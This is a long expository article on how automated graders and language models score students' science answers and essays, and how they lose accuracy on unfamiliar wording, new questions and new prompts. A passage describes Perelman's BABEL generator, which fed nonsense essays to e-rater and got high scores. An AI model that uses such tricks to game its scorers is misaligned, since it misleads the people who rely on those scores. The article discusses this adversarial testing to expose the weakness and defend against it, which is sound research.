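But the researchers did not test this explanation. They did not record lectures or compare the instructors' phrases with the students'. The textbook or differences in what the students had learned at school could have had the same effect. The researchers also do not report when in the course each group answered the questions. Students who had just finished the lectures on evolution would probably use more technical terms than students who had not yet started them.

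A proper test would need at least two classes with different instructors and the same textbook. Researchers could record the lectures, list the phrases that only one instructor used, and check whether those phrases appeared more often in that class's answers after the lectures than before. They would then have to check whether the grader rejected correct answers containing those phrases, because students could copy their lecturer's wording without losing marks if the grader already recognized it.

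Ross Nehm, one of the study's four authors, returned to the subject in *AI in biology education assessment* (2024), a review of a decade of research. He lists instructors' ways of speaking among the influences on automated scoring, along with disciplinary language, the characteristics of English learners and writing fatigue. He concludes that developers cannot cleanly separate a grader from the teaching around it. His list places the 2011 suggestion in a wider account, but it does not show how large each influence is or how often it causes a correct answer to lose marks.

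### A larger grader for the same subject

The research that Nehm reviews centres on EvoGrader, a free web service that scores explanations of evolution. In *EvoGrader* (2014), Moharreri, Ha and Nehm describe training it on 10,270 explanations by 2,978 people, from students outside biology to professors of evolutionary science. Scoring those explanations took about 685 hours. A training set this large and varied is the obvious way to fill the gaps that appeared in 2011, since it contains many more ways to express each idea.

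Two steps in building the grader make it harder for it to learn that rare wording can be correct. The program still drops very infrequent words. The developers may also remove training answers that the model misclassifies, then retrain it. They say these answers usually contain a spelling mistake or a wrong human score, but that in many cases the reason is not apparent. A correct answer in rare wording is also likely to be misclassified. Removing it makes the remaining answers easier to fit, but takes away some of the evidence that the wording is acceptable.

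The 2014 tests used two sets of 1,100 new answers. One set came from a single university in the Midwest, in response to questions the system was designed for. The other came from students at 59 institutions, in response to another researcher's question about orchid leaves. Recall is the share of answers containing a concept that the grader credits for it. For variation, *EvoGrader* reports a recall of 90.5% on the first set and 78.8% on the second, so the grader missed 9.5% of the correct statements in the first and 21.2% in the second. Raw agreement fell only from 95.6% to 94.4%, partly because fewer of the orchid answers mentioned variation.

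For heredity, recall fell much less, from 84.6% to 80.4%. This resembles the 2011 result, in which heredity was the most stable concept. But the question and the students both changed between the two sets, so the figures do not show how much of the loss came from new students wording their answers differently.

### Technical language and English learners

Answers about evolution are hard to grade because some of the vocabulary also has an everyday meaning. People say an animal "adapts" when it gets used to the cold, but in biology a population adapts over generations. A grader therefore has to decide whether a student who writes "adapt" has understood the biology or has a common misconception.

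Pan and Nehm (2025), in *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations*, gave 1,000 explanations to EvoGrader and to six language models, which received the rubric but no scored examples. One student wrote that environmental influences "may have prompted a need for adaptation" in a plant. The experts and EvoGrader did not find the misconception that individuals evolve by getting used to their surroundings, but all six language models marked it as present.

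Over the whole test, GPT-4o made 703 errors in 9,000 judgments, while EvoGrader made 160. Its kappa on differential survival was 0.70, compared with 0.91 for EvoGrader. Pan and Nehm attribute part of the difference to EvoGrader's training on answers that closely resembled the test answers. They do not say whether any of the 1,000 test answers were among the 10,270 used to build EvoGrader, and any overlap would have inflated EvoGrader's scores. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the prompts were basic. The results are better evidence that the vocabulary of evolution is hard to interpret than that today's language models would do worse than EvoGrader.

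The difficulty also occurs in subjects other than evolution. *Automated Scoring in Learning Progression-Based Assessment* (2025) describes graders built on pretrained language models for five science questions. Overall, they were about as accurate as human scorers, but they had trouble with answers that contained complex scientific terms or atypical language errors.

The second of these weaknesses could affect students who are still learning English. In explanations of evolution, English learners misspell about twice as many words as other students, although misspellings are uncommon in both groups. But spelling is only a small part of the question. A student who does not know the usual English phrase may describe the idea in a roundabout way, which a word-count model is poor at recognizing. Comparing misspellings does not measure how often this happens.

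In 2011 Ha and colleagues warned that they could not be sure their models would work for all biology students. Earlier research at a college with many English learners had found broadly the same ideas about evolution as research on mainly white student groups. But students with the same ideas may still word them differently, and Ha and colleagues called for collecting more answers from English learners.

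### Change within a single course

The 2011 study compared different groups of students, each at a single point in time. It shows that a fixed grader can lose accuracy when groups word the same idea differently, even if the standard for a correct answer stays the same. It cannot show whether this also happens with one class between September and December.

The change within a course could be smaller, since the students, instructor and textbook stay the same. It could also be larger, because a biology course teaches students to replace everyday language with technical language. Pan and Nehm note that students' jargon changes as they become more competent, and cite research on classifying students' expertise from their writing. But students' knowledge changes along with their vocabulary. A student who starts to write "differential survival" in November may have understood the idea all along,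 or may have learned it with the term.

This matters for anyone who uses a grader to measure learning. *EvoGrader* recommends its system for testing students before and after a course, and *Emerging patterns of understanding* uses machine learning to trace how older school pupils' ideas about evolution develop. Suppose that 60 students in a class of 100 can explain differential survival both before and after a course, but switch from everyday to technical language. If a grader recognises 70% of correct answers in everyday language and 95% of those in technical language, it will credit 42 students at the start and 57 at the end. The apparent gain of 15 students comes entirely from the change in vocabulary. These numbers are invented, but any grader that recognises one style of correct answer more reliably than the other would produce the same kind of error.

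The closest thing to a study over time comes from physics. In *Applying machine learning models in multi-institutional studies can generate bias*, Fussell, Sundstrom and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 1,216 survey answers from laboratory students at one university. The students had described what they discussed with their classmates, and the model had to detect whether they mentioned group work or physics concepts. A year later, the researchers applied it to answers from new students at the same university and at three others.

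The researchers drew small samples of answers and compared the model's estimate of how common each topic was with a human count. They then used a chi-squared statistic to check whether the pattern of errors at the first university also held at the others. A value around 1 or below means it did, allowing for chance, and a much higher value means it did not.

| University | Group work | Physics concepts |
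|---|---|---|
| 1 (source of the training answers) | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.83 | Too few answers to test |
| 3 | 2.17 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 4.44 |

The model transferred well to the second university for group work, but not to the third or fourth for either topic. It also tended to underestimate how often students mentioned physics concepts, even at the university where it had been trained. Fussell and colleagues suggest that students elsewhere may have discussed group work in ways that did not appear in the training answers. They say the errors at the first university may have come from the change of year or from having a different team score the new answers. A new team may have applied a different standard, so this comparison lacks the main strength of the 2011 study. The survey also had no right answers, so no student lost a mark when the model missed a topic.

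The studies by Ha and colleagues and by Fussell and colleagues did not follow one class through a term or compare an instructor's words with the students' answers, and neither did the 2014 and 2025 tests of EvoGrader. Any claim about changes within a course is therefore still an inference from differences between courses.

A study could test whether newly taught terms cause the grader to reject correct answers by giving the same class equivalent questions every few weeks and leaving the grader unchanged. Human scorers would mark all the answers at the end, in random order and without the dates, so that their standard could not shift as the course went on. The researchers would then calculate what share of the answers the scorers judged correct had been rejected by the grader in each round, separately for answers with and without the new terms. If the new terms cause the rejections, that share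 should rise among answers that use them soon after the lecture that introduced them, and stay level among the rest.

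## New questions and new material within a subject

In the comparisons between courses and universities, new students answered old questions. Teachers also write new questions, and a grader is usually less accurate when it scores answers to a question that was not in its training set. This drop does not measure the effect of unfamiliar wording alone, because a new question changes much more than the words that students use.

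### Three tests from a 2013 competition

*SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the competition that gave the field its standard tests. Nine teams built programs to label students' answers from two collections. Beetle had 56 questions on basic electricity, which students answered while using a tutoring program. SciEntsBank had 197 questions from 15 areas of school science. For each answer, a team's program received the question and a reference answer and chose one of five labels: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject (such as "I don't know").

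For the unseen-answers test, the organisers held back some of the answers to each training question. For the unseen-questions test, they held back every answer to certain questions but left other questions on the same subjects in the training set. For the unseen-domains test, which only SciEntsBank had, they held back everything from three of the 15 domains.

They also removed questions with several unrelated right answers, so the collections mostly test whether a program can recognise one expected answer in other words. For a question about separating salt from water, the reference answer was "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt", and one student wrote "The water dried up and left the salt".

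The table gives F1 scores for SciEntsBank. F1 combines how often a program was right when it used a label with how many of that label's true cases it found. The organisers averaged F1 over the labels, giving more weight to common ones.

| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Median system | 0.535 | 0.397 | 0.422 |
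| Word-overlap baseline | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |

The baseline mostly counted the words an answer shared with the question and the reference answer. The median system beat it easily on unseen answers but scored slightly below it on unseen questions. The same thing happened on Beetle, where the median score on unseen questions was 0.445 and the baseline's was 0.463.

Comparing CoMeT and SoftCardinality links the losses to learning from the individual words in answers. CoMeT had a component that did this, and its score halved on new questions. SoftCardinality relied on overlap between texts and lost little. Galhardi, de Mattos Senefonte and colleagues later built a grader for the same data (*Exploring Distinct Features for Automatic Short Answer Grading*). They used word sequences only in the unseen-answers test, because the words that matter differ from question to question.

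A word can therefore mislead a grader on a new question even if it appeared hundreds of times in the grader's training data. The grader that missed "mutant gene" had too little data on that phrase. A grader trained on the earlier voltage question has plenty of examples of "battery", but they are misleading when the question is about a power source.

### Newer graders on new questions

The gap on SciEntsBank has narrowed considerably since 2013. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, built a system that finds scored answers similar to the new one and gives them to a language model, along with the question and the reference answer. On a three-label version of the task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 78.7% of unseen answers to familiar questions, 76.9% of answers to unseen questions and 73.4% of answers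 from unseen domains. CoMeT's figures on that version were 71.3%, 54.6% and 57.9%. The newer system was about 7 points better on familiar questions and 22 points better on new ones.

On Beetle, with all five labels, the same system's accuracy was 73.6% on unseen answers but only 22.3% on unseen questions. Wang and Ormerod compare this with the 20% expected from random guessing, but a program that labels every answer "correct" would have scored 42%, because 344 of the 819 answers were correct. Two other Claude models did about as badly. Accuracy this low looks more like the result of a fault in the setup than of hard questions, though Wang and Ormerod do not explain it.

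In *I understand why I got this grade*, Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues (2024) found that trained graders were much less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. They used EngSAF, a collection of 5,814 answers to 119 exam questions from 25 engineering courses. Their best grader, a trained version of the language model Mistral-7B, was right on 75.4% of unseen answers to questions it had seen and 58.7% of answers to unseen questions. They describe this drop of 16.7 percentage points as about 23%, which is relative to the starting figure.

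The courses had fewer than five questions each on average, so the training set could contain only a few from the same course as a new question. Different instructors and teaching assistants marked different courses. A new question could therefore involve both an unfamiliar topic and an unfamiliar marker. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that markers' habits partly explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were not trained on the data, reached only 48.9% and 47.4% on the unseen answers.

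The same trained grader did much better in a real end-of-semester exam, where its labels were right 92.5% of the time. But this accuracy was measured differently. Three teaching assistants looked at the labels the grader had given to 50 answers and judged whether each was correct. People who see a label first may accept one that they would not have chosen themselves.

*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark of 14 collections of essays and short answers, provides more recent figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three language models tested, had an F1 of 0.72 on Beetle and SciEntsBank. The test sets are exactly as large as the original ones combined, and the paper gives no separate result for new questions.

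They also tried prompts whose five scored examples came from a different collection. When the examples were ASAP short answers and the task was to score English writing by Chinese high-school students, agreement with human scorers fell by 9% to 17%, depending on the model. The writing included letters and short compositions, which have little in common with science answers, so this was a bigger change than a new question in the same course.

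### New questions on the same concepts

Automated graders handle a new question better if it calls for the same ideas as the questions they were trained on. *Transformer-based Hebrew NLP models for Short Answer Scoring in Biology* (Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2023) uses three questions about why physical activity becomes difficult for smokers, people with anaemia and travellers at high altitude. In each case, a shortage of oxygen leads to a shortage of energy, so one rubric of 13 points covers all three questions, although a few points apply only to some of them. The researchers trained graders on two of the questions and tested them on different students' answers to the third.

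They found no statistically significant loss compared with graders trained on the test question itself. This is good evidence that transfer is possible, but results for individual questions changed substantially in both directions. For the smoking question, average kappa was 0.78 with training on that question and 0.61 without it. For the altitude question, average kappa was 0.59 with such training and 0.68 without it, on the rubric points where both can be compared.

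Transfer worked best for points that depend on a particular term. One point requires the phrase "cellular respiration", and its kappa was at least 0.96 on every new question. Transfer failed for the point about how much oxygen binds to red blood cells, where kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.00 on the smoking question and from 0.61 to 0.01 on the altitude question. This point did not apply to the anaemia question, so each grader had only one question to learn it from. The cause also differs between the two questions, because carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen in a smoker's blood, while a traveller at high altitude breathes thin air. The point was also much harder on the altitude question, where 30% of students earned it, compared with 78% on the smoking question. Any of these factors may have contributed to the failure, and so may the wording.

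*Building Robust Content Scoring Models for Student Explanations of Social Justice Science Issues* (Bradford, Linn and colleagues, 2024) tested how well automated graders transfer between two school science units, one on air pollution and asthma and the other on heat in cities. Both units asked whether an environmental hazard affects everyone equally. The researchers expected the graders to transfer because the units share many high-scoring phrases, and a phrase that scored high in one was unlikely to score low in the other.

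Graders trained on 1,690 asthma answers did about as well on heat answers as graders trained on heat answers, or better. Their quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.75 and 0.91 on the three scores the researchers measured. Graders trained on the 548 heat answers did less well on asthma answers, with values between 0.55 and 0.82.

Bradford and colleagues also describe a good answer that lost credit. A student explained that people of colour suffer more from climate change "due to redlining and the zoning of housing". Redlining was the American practice of denying loans and services to neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. The human scorer and the asthma-trained grader gave the answer the top score of 2 for its ideas about justice, but a grader trained on both units gave it 1. The asthma-trained grader also scored five other heat answers correctly, while the combined grader scored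 them too low. The heat-trained grader gave low justice scores too, averaging 0.45 where the human average was 0.66. The researchers suggest that its training answers contained different ideas about justice from the new ones. If so, unfamiliar ideas as well as unfamiliar wording led to its low scores.

### One physics exam, scored three times

The newest results come from a system that had no scored answers to learn from. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three AI systems on the same handwritten thermodynamics exam, taken by 252 consenting students at ETH Zurich in January 2024. The first two systems, from studies published in 2024 and 2025, turned the handwriting and diagrams into text before scoring them. The 2026 system gave the language model GPT-6 Astra each student's complete paper, with the questions, worked solutions and a rubric of 95 criteria that listed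 acceptable alternatives.

Kortemeyer measured how closely the AI's total scores followed the teaching assistants' using R², the share of the variation in the AI's scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. R² was 0.46 for the 2024 system, between 0.43 and 0.48 for versions of the 2025 system, and 0.94 for the 2026 system. The gain was largest on a question that asked for a diagram, where R² rose from 0.003 to 0.80. The fitted line for the 2026 totals was nearly parallel to the line of perfect agreement and less than two points above it, on an exam worth 69.5 points. The 2026 system was therefore slightly more generous overall than the teaching assistants, though it could still have denied credit for individual correct steps.

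The result shows that a current system can score a complex exam without first learning from hundreds of marked papers. But Kortemeyer lists several limits. The study covered a single exam, and the rubric and procedure changed along with the model, so the model alone may not explain the improvement. No one re-marked the papers to settle disagreements between the AI and the teaching assistants. High agreement on total scores can also hide errors that cancel out. The questions and solutions may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and Kortemeyer calls for tests on new exams. The system also flagged for human review parts of the exam that made up 37% of the scoring judgments.

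### Errors on half-right answers

The effect of a new question can also depend on how good the answers are. In their 2026 study of the smoking and anaemia questions, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues trained or prompted the graders with answers from 669 students, then tested the graders on answers that 152 other students had written two years later. Most of the graders' errors were on answers of middling quality.

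More examples reduced those errors. The table shows how many of the ten rubric points each grader misjudged, on average, for answers that deserved exactly five.

| Grader | Smoking | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two examples | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| Trained classifiers, 669 answers | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| Second human expert | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The study does not report whether the errors on these answers were too harsh or too lenient, but any error on an answer that deserves all ten points is a false negative. Although the trained classifiers had the best overall agreement, they wrongly withheld an average of 1.18 points on complete answers to the anaemia question, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o withheld none. Each average depends on few answers, because the 152 answers are spread over eleven score levels, and the study does not examine why the classifiers missed these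 points.

Claude Opus 4.5 made many more errors on one question than on another, even though the two questions shared a rubric and the same students answered both. It misjudged an average of 0.91 points per answer on the smoking question and 3.86 on the anaemia question. On anaemia answers that deserved no points, the average was 5.57, and all of these errors were credit for points the students had not made. Unfamiliar wording would more naturally cause a grader to miss points that students had made, so it is an unlikely explanation for the lower agreement on anaemia.

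The two-year gap is less informative than it could be because the researchers did not also test the graders on answers from the original year. One data-mining course had a gap between past and current exams.

### What changes along with the words

A new question usually comes with a new reference answer or rubric. The question may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which changes how often each score is the correct one, and it may use a different scale. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) had to leave the ASAP short answers out of one comparison because the number of score levels varies between ASAP questions, and the grader they were testing could only choose from a fixed set.

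Different scoring scales may also explain an odd result in *S-GRADES*. When Seuti and Ray Choudhury had models score one collection of essays using prompt examples from another, Llama 4 Scout's agreement with human scorers fell by 96%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 9%. Scores went up to 6 in the collection that supplied the examples, but up to 60 in part of the collection being scored. A model that copied the scale of its examples would give badly wrong scores even if it understood the essays well.

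An experiment by Wang and Ormerod gives the best evidence on how much of the drop comes from wording. They kept the students' answers the same and changed only the other information in the prompt. The figures are the percentages of SciEntsBank answers that Claude 3 Haiku labelled correctly.

| Information given with the student's answer | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
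| None | 72.1 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| Reference answer | 73.8 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
| Question | 74.8 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| Question and reference answer | 76.5 | 73.1 | 68.8 |

When the grader had only the student's answer, its accuracy was 25 points lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers. Adding the question and reference answer reduced the gap to 3 points. The students' wording was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so most of the original gap must have come from missing information about the question and its correct answer.

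The remaining 3 points don't isolate the effect of wording either. The reference answer contains some of the new vocabulary, so it may have helped the model with unfamiliar words as well as with the marking standard. Similarly, when Wang and Ormerod let the system look up scored answers from the new domains, its accuracy there rose from 69.1% to as much as 80.3%, but those answers supplied both the wording used in those domains and examples of how answers there were marked.

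### An experiment with matched pairs

To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers would need pairs of correct answers that differ only in whether they use a term absent from the grader's training set. Suppose a grader was trained on answers that never use the term "differential survival". Researchers could take a correct answer that expresses the idea in familiar words and make a copy that uses the term instead. Biologists who do not know the purpose of the study would check that both versions deserve full credit, and the grader would then score both.

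Other weaknesses in the answer, such as a misspelling or a tangled sentence, appear in both versions and so cannot explain a difference between them. If *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the grader accepts only the familiar version, and *c* the number in which it accepts only the unfamiliar one, the penalty for the new term is:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

In an invented test with 400 pairs of answers, the grader accepts only the familiar version in 40 pairs and only the unfamiliar version in 10. The penalty for the unfamiliar term is (40 − 10)/400, or 7.5 percentage points. If the term made no difference, a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

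The researchers should collect answers before and after the lecture that introduces the term, then add the term to the earlier answers and replace it with everyday words in the later ones. A similar penalty in both sets would suggest that the term causes it, rather than another change in how students write after the lecture. A fixed grader gives the same text the same score on any date, but the penalty affects more answers once students start using the term. If 5% of correct answers contain the term before the lecture and 60% do afterwards, then with a penalty of 7.5 points, the share of correct answers marked wrong because of the term rises from about 0.4% to 4.5%. The teacher should also score a sample of the pairs at both times, in case the lecture changes which answers deserve full credit.

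Some answer pairs should swap one familiar phrase for another, since any edit can change a grader's score a little. Others should start from wrong answers, to check that the grader doesn't mark them correct just because they contain the new term.

Researchers could also run the experiment without rewriting any answers. They would train two copies of a grader on equally large sets of answers, one that includes answers containing "differential survival" and one that replaces those with other answers of similar quality. Both copies would then score the same new answers. Any difference in their scores on answers that use the term would come from the training sets, because the text, the question and the rubric would be identical. This only requires a large collection of scored answers, and several already exist.

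None of the studies described so far used such pairs. Deng and colleagues came close by replacing words with synonyms, but in the cases they examined, the replacements had changed or garbled the meaning. In *Automatic short answer grading with SBERT on out-of-sample questions*, Condor, Litster and Pardos instead varied how the grader represented words. They used 5,550 answers to 33 questions about algebra, scored from 0 to 4. Some of their graders only counted words, while others used embeddings of words or whole sentences, which can relate a new expression to a familiar one. If unfamiliar words caused most of the drop on new questions, the embeddings should have reduced it.

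Word and sentence embeddings made little difference. Average accuracy was lower on new questions than on new answers to known questions by 24 points for graders that counted words, 19 points for those using word embeddings and 23 points for those using sentence embeddings. This suggests that something other than vocabulary caused most of the loss, but the graders did too poorly on new questions for the test to show much difference between them. All three kinds were right between 36% and 40% of the time, and always choosing the most common score would have been right 37% of the time. They had lost almost everything they learned, so their results cannot show how much of the loss came from vocabulary.

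## Essay scoring, where rare words can help or hurt

The matched-pairs experiment suits short answers because "differential survival" and its everyday equivalent deserve the same mark, but in an essay they might not. For the persuasive essays in the ASAP collection that *ARGUE-TIRA* uses, annotators scored word choice separately, based on whether the vocabulary was apt and effective. A precise technical term can therefore earn credit that a vaguer word would not, and a pompous term can lose credit.

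Early programs could not judge whether a word was apt, so they measured something that tends to accompany good word choice. In 1966 Ellis Page suggested counting the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words. This works only as long as the writers who use uncommon words are mostly those who choose their words well.

### Two opposite effects in e-rater

Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) gives enough of the program's formulas to work out how an unfamiliar word affects a score. That version combined ten features, most of which concerned errors and structure. Two measured general vocabulary, by how rare and how long the words were. Two more compared an essay's words with those of earlier essays on the same prompt. Attali and Burstein expected good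 essays on a prompt to resemble each other in word choice, and poor essays to do the same.

In an invented example, 512 students have written about closing a city centre to cars, and people have scored their essays from 1 to 6. A new, very short essay has only three words left after the program drops words like "the": "traffic", "health" and "pollution". A second version replaces "pollution" with "particulates", the fine particles in dirty air. The new term is more exact but rare in general English. Only one of the 512 earlier essays contains it, and that essay scored below 6.

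The general vocabulary feature uses an index that gives common words high values. Suppose the values are 55 for "traffic", 60 for "health", 50 for "pollution" and 30 for "particulates". If a writer who used the first three words replaces "pollution" with "particulates", the average falls from 55 to 48.3, which indicates rarer vocabulary and raises the essay's score on this feature.

For the comparison with earlier essays, e-rater gives each word *i* a weight:

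$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{F_{\max}} \times \log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

*F*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the essay uses the word, *F*<sub>max</sub> is the count for its most frequent word, *N* is the number of training essays, and *N*<sub>i</sub> is the number that contain the word. If "traffic" occurs in 256 of the training essays, "pollution" in 128 and "health" in 64, their weights are 1, 2 and 3 with base-2 logarithms. "Particulates" gets a weight of 9.

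The program also computes weights for the essays at each score level, taken together. Suppose the essays that scored 6 have weights of 1 for "traffic", 2 for "pollution" and 1.5 for "health". The cosine, now with weights instead of a count of shared words, is:

$$\text{"pollution": } \frac{1 + 4 + 4.5}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{7.25}} = 0.94 \qquad \text{"particulates": } \frac{1 + 4.5}{\sqrt{91}\,\sqrt{7.25}} = 0.21$$

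The essay is now more sophisticated by one measure but much less similar to the best essays by the other. Real essays have hundreds of words, so a single term would change both figures far less.

The formula is undefined for a word that appears in none of the training essays, because it would divide by zero. If the program skipped such a word, the similarity would be 0.65, so a term that nobody had used before would hurt the student less than a term that one person had used.

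Whether rare words help or hurt overall depends on the weights in the final score, which varied between tests. Similarity to the top essays had no weight in the models for 7th, 11th and 12th grade, but it had 13% of the weight for one of the two essay types in the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. The two prompt-specific features together averaged 15% of the weight, and Attali and Burstein found that models without them agreed with human readers about as well. On the other GMAT essay type, where content should matter a lot, kappa was 0.32 for models built for each prompt and 0.31 for a general model that didn't use the prompt's vocabulary.

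*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) gives a later list of e-rater's features, which doesn't include a comparison with earlier essays on the prompt. The vocabulary feature's name suggests that it uses a median, which one rare word hardly changes. But the 2016 version of e-rater added a measure of grammaticality based on how often words occur together, and an unusual word can affect that measure.

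### Perelman's nonsense essays

Les Perelman, who directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that e-rater rewards pretentious wording whether or not it means anything. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, basing it largely on the published description of e-rater. The program turns up to three keywords into a nonsense essay full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

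That essay scored 6 out of 6 on an ETS practice site for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports submitting 38 essays, which scored between 4 and 6. Sixteen got the top score, and 14 of those were 950 to 999 words long. Perelman considers length a major influence on e-rater's scores, so the experiment shows that a meaningless essay could score well, but not how much rare words raised the scores.

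ETS researchers had tested rare words more directly by replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this changes at most ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a student who had memorised a word list could use many more.

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, then generated 106,239 BABEL essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter on several tasks, but they acknowledge that its scores were still much too high. They therefore built a separate program to detect BABEL's combination of features. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. Among 434,656 essays written by people in real tests, it flagged 90, by the counts for the separate tasks. Human readers had given all but one of these the lowest score or none at all,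 so the detector was not flagging good writers for their large vocabularies.

Perelman replied that it solves a problem nobody has, since no student can run the generator in an exam. Students can still pad their essays and memorise impressive words. Cahill and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to write like BABEL, and expect essays with only some nonsense to be harder to identify. In the GRE, a human reader also scores each essay, and a second reader scores it if the first disagrees with e-rater. A test that doesn't have a human read every essay lacks this protection against nonsense.

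In this dispute, rare words get too much credit rather than too little. An earlier ETS study also found that experts could trick e-rater into scoring an essay too high more easily than too low. The general vocabulary features may underrate a student who writes plainly and well. A student who writes "particulates" is more likely to lose marks under a scorer that compares essays with earlier ones.

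### Prompts that the scorer has not seen

Many of the high agreement figures for essay scoring come from prompts that were also in the training data, so they are not estimates of accuracy on new prompts. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025) reached a QWK of 0.81 with models trained on 3,192 essays from TOEFL11, a collection from a test of English as a foreign language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that the test essays answered the same eight prompts as the training essays, and that the scale had only three bands. *ARGUE-TIRA* achieved an average QWK of 0.762 with a model designed to learn from six ASAP prompts together.

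Some researchers have run that test. Wang and Gayed (2026) trained GPT-3.5 on one prompt and found that it could score essays on another, but they had only two prompts. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* uses a stricter test, training on two prompts from outside TOEFL11 and scoring essays on the prompts inside it. *Activations as Features* (2025) builds simple scoring models on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads an essay, and these scoring models did well on prompts missing from their training data. The proposed explanation is that the language model represents essay quality in a way that carries over between topics. Such a scorer would depend less on the words that earlier students used.

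New prompts can also change what a score means. *ARGUE-TIRA* notes that "content" means developing a position in a persuasive essay, but means using the supplied text in an essay about a reading passage. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) therefore tests changing only the rubric separately from changing both the rubric and the essays.

Some prompts are harder to score than others, even for a grader trained on all of them. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, trained a small language model on essays from all eight ASAP prompts to separate high-quality essays from low-quality ones. Its accuracy on held-out essays ranged from 73.0% to 92.4% across prompts. A grader that reaches 73% on a prompt it has never seen may therefore be doing as well as one trained on that prompt, so researchers need to compare the two.

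### Testing a score after the vocabulary changes

Agreement with human scorers is not enough to show that a program measures writing. Attali and Burstein observe that a program which considered only the length of an essay could agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Debelak and Ziegler propose further checks:

- score the two halves of an essay separately and see whether the results are consistent
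- make small changes that should not matter and see whether the score stays the same
- damage the essay and see whether the score falls
- compare accuracy, and the direction of errors, across groups of essays

They did not study vocabulary that changes over time, but the comparison across groups could also be used to compare essays with and without a new term. Students who use the term may also write differently in other ways, though.

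Matched pairs like those described earlier would avoid that problem, but because word choice can deserve credit in an essay, people have to score both versions too:

$$\text{excess change} = (M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}) - (H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

*M* is the machine's average score and *H* is the human average, each measured for essays with the new term and for essays with the old one. If replacing "pollution" with "particulates" raises the human average from 4.0 to 4.1 but lowers the machine's from 4.0 to 3.7, the excess change is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. A machine whose average stayed at 4.0 would look stable, but it would still score the better word 0.1 too low.

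Researchers should also put the new term where it makes no sense, or keep the vocabulary and make the argument illogical. The score should fall in both cases. If it doesn't, the program probably rewards the term itself, which is Perelman's complaint.

The choice of statistic also matters. Debelak and Ziegler inserted ten random letters into each essay and found that 8.9% of their test essays dropped from the high category to the low one, while only 0.1% moved up. With 50 random letters, 22.6% dropped. The correlation they used, Yule's Q, stayed above 0.99 in both cases. A scorer could therefore penalise new vocabulary quite heavily and still pass a test that relied on this correlation alone. Their framework also calls for the average change in score, which would reveal the penalty.

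### The Texas scoring engine

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR. A redesign of the tests had greatly increased the number of written answers, and the state expected the engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the engine was trained on 3,000 responses that humans had scored in two rounds. It does not learn from new answers as it scores them.

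The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the safeguards. The engine scores every English-language response first. People then rescore at least 25% of them, and the human scores replace the engine's. For each question, the engine has to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. A person also scores a response when the engine has low confidence in its score, often because the response falls between two score points.

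A response can also go to a human scorer because of unfamiliar vocabulary, but the agency describes this rule in two ways. One description covers responses whose vocabulary "does not overlap" with the training responses, and the other covers responses that use words not seen in training. An ordinary essay that contained "particulates" might go to a person under the second description, but it would stay with the engine under the first, because most of its other words would be familiar.

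Chris Rozunick, who oversaw test development at the agency, told The Texas Tribune that the system "does not penalize students who answer differently". But a former human scorer predicted in The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) that students who write in a flowery way would get lower scores than they deserve. Neither gave figures on essays with unusual wording.

### Why the Dallas figures are not an error rate

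In 2025 the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests for human rescoring, and 35% received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 tests.

These tests were not a random sample. A review costs $50 unless the score goes up, so a district has good reason to submit the tests whose scores look most likely to rise. Suppose 1,000 of a district's 50,000 tests have scores that are too low. If its staff submit 2,000 suspicious results, including 700 of those 1,000, then 35% of the submitted scores will rise, although only 2% of all the scores were too low.

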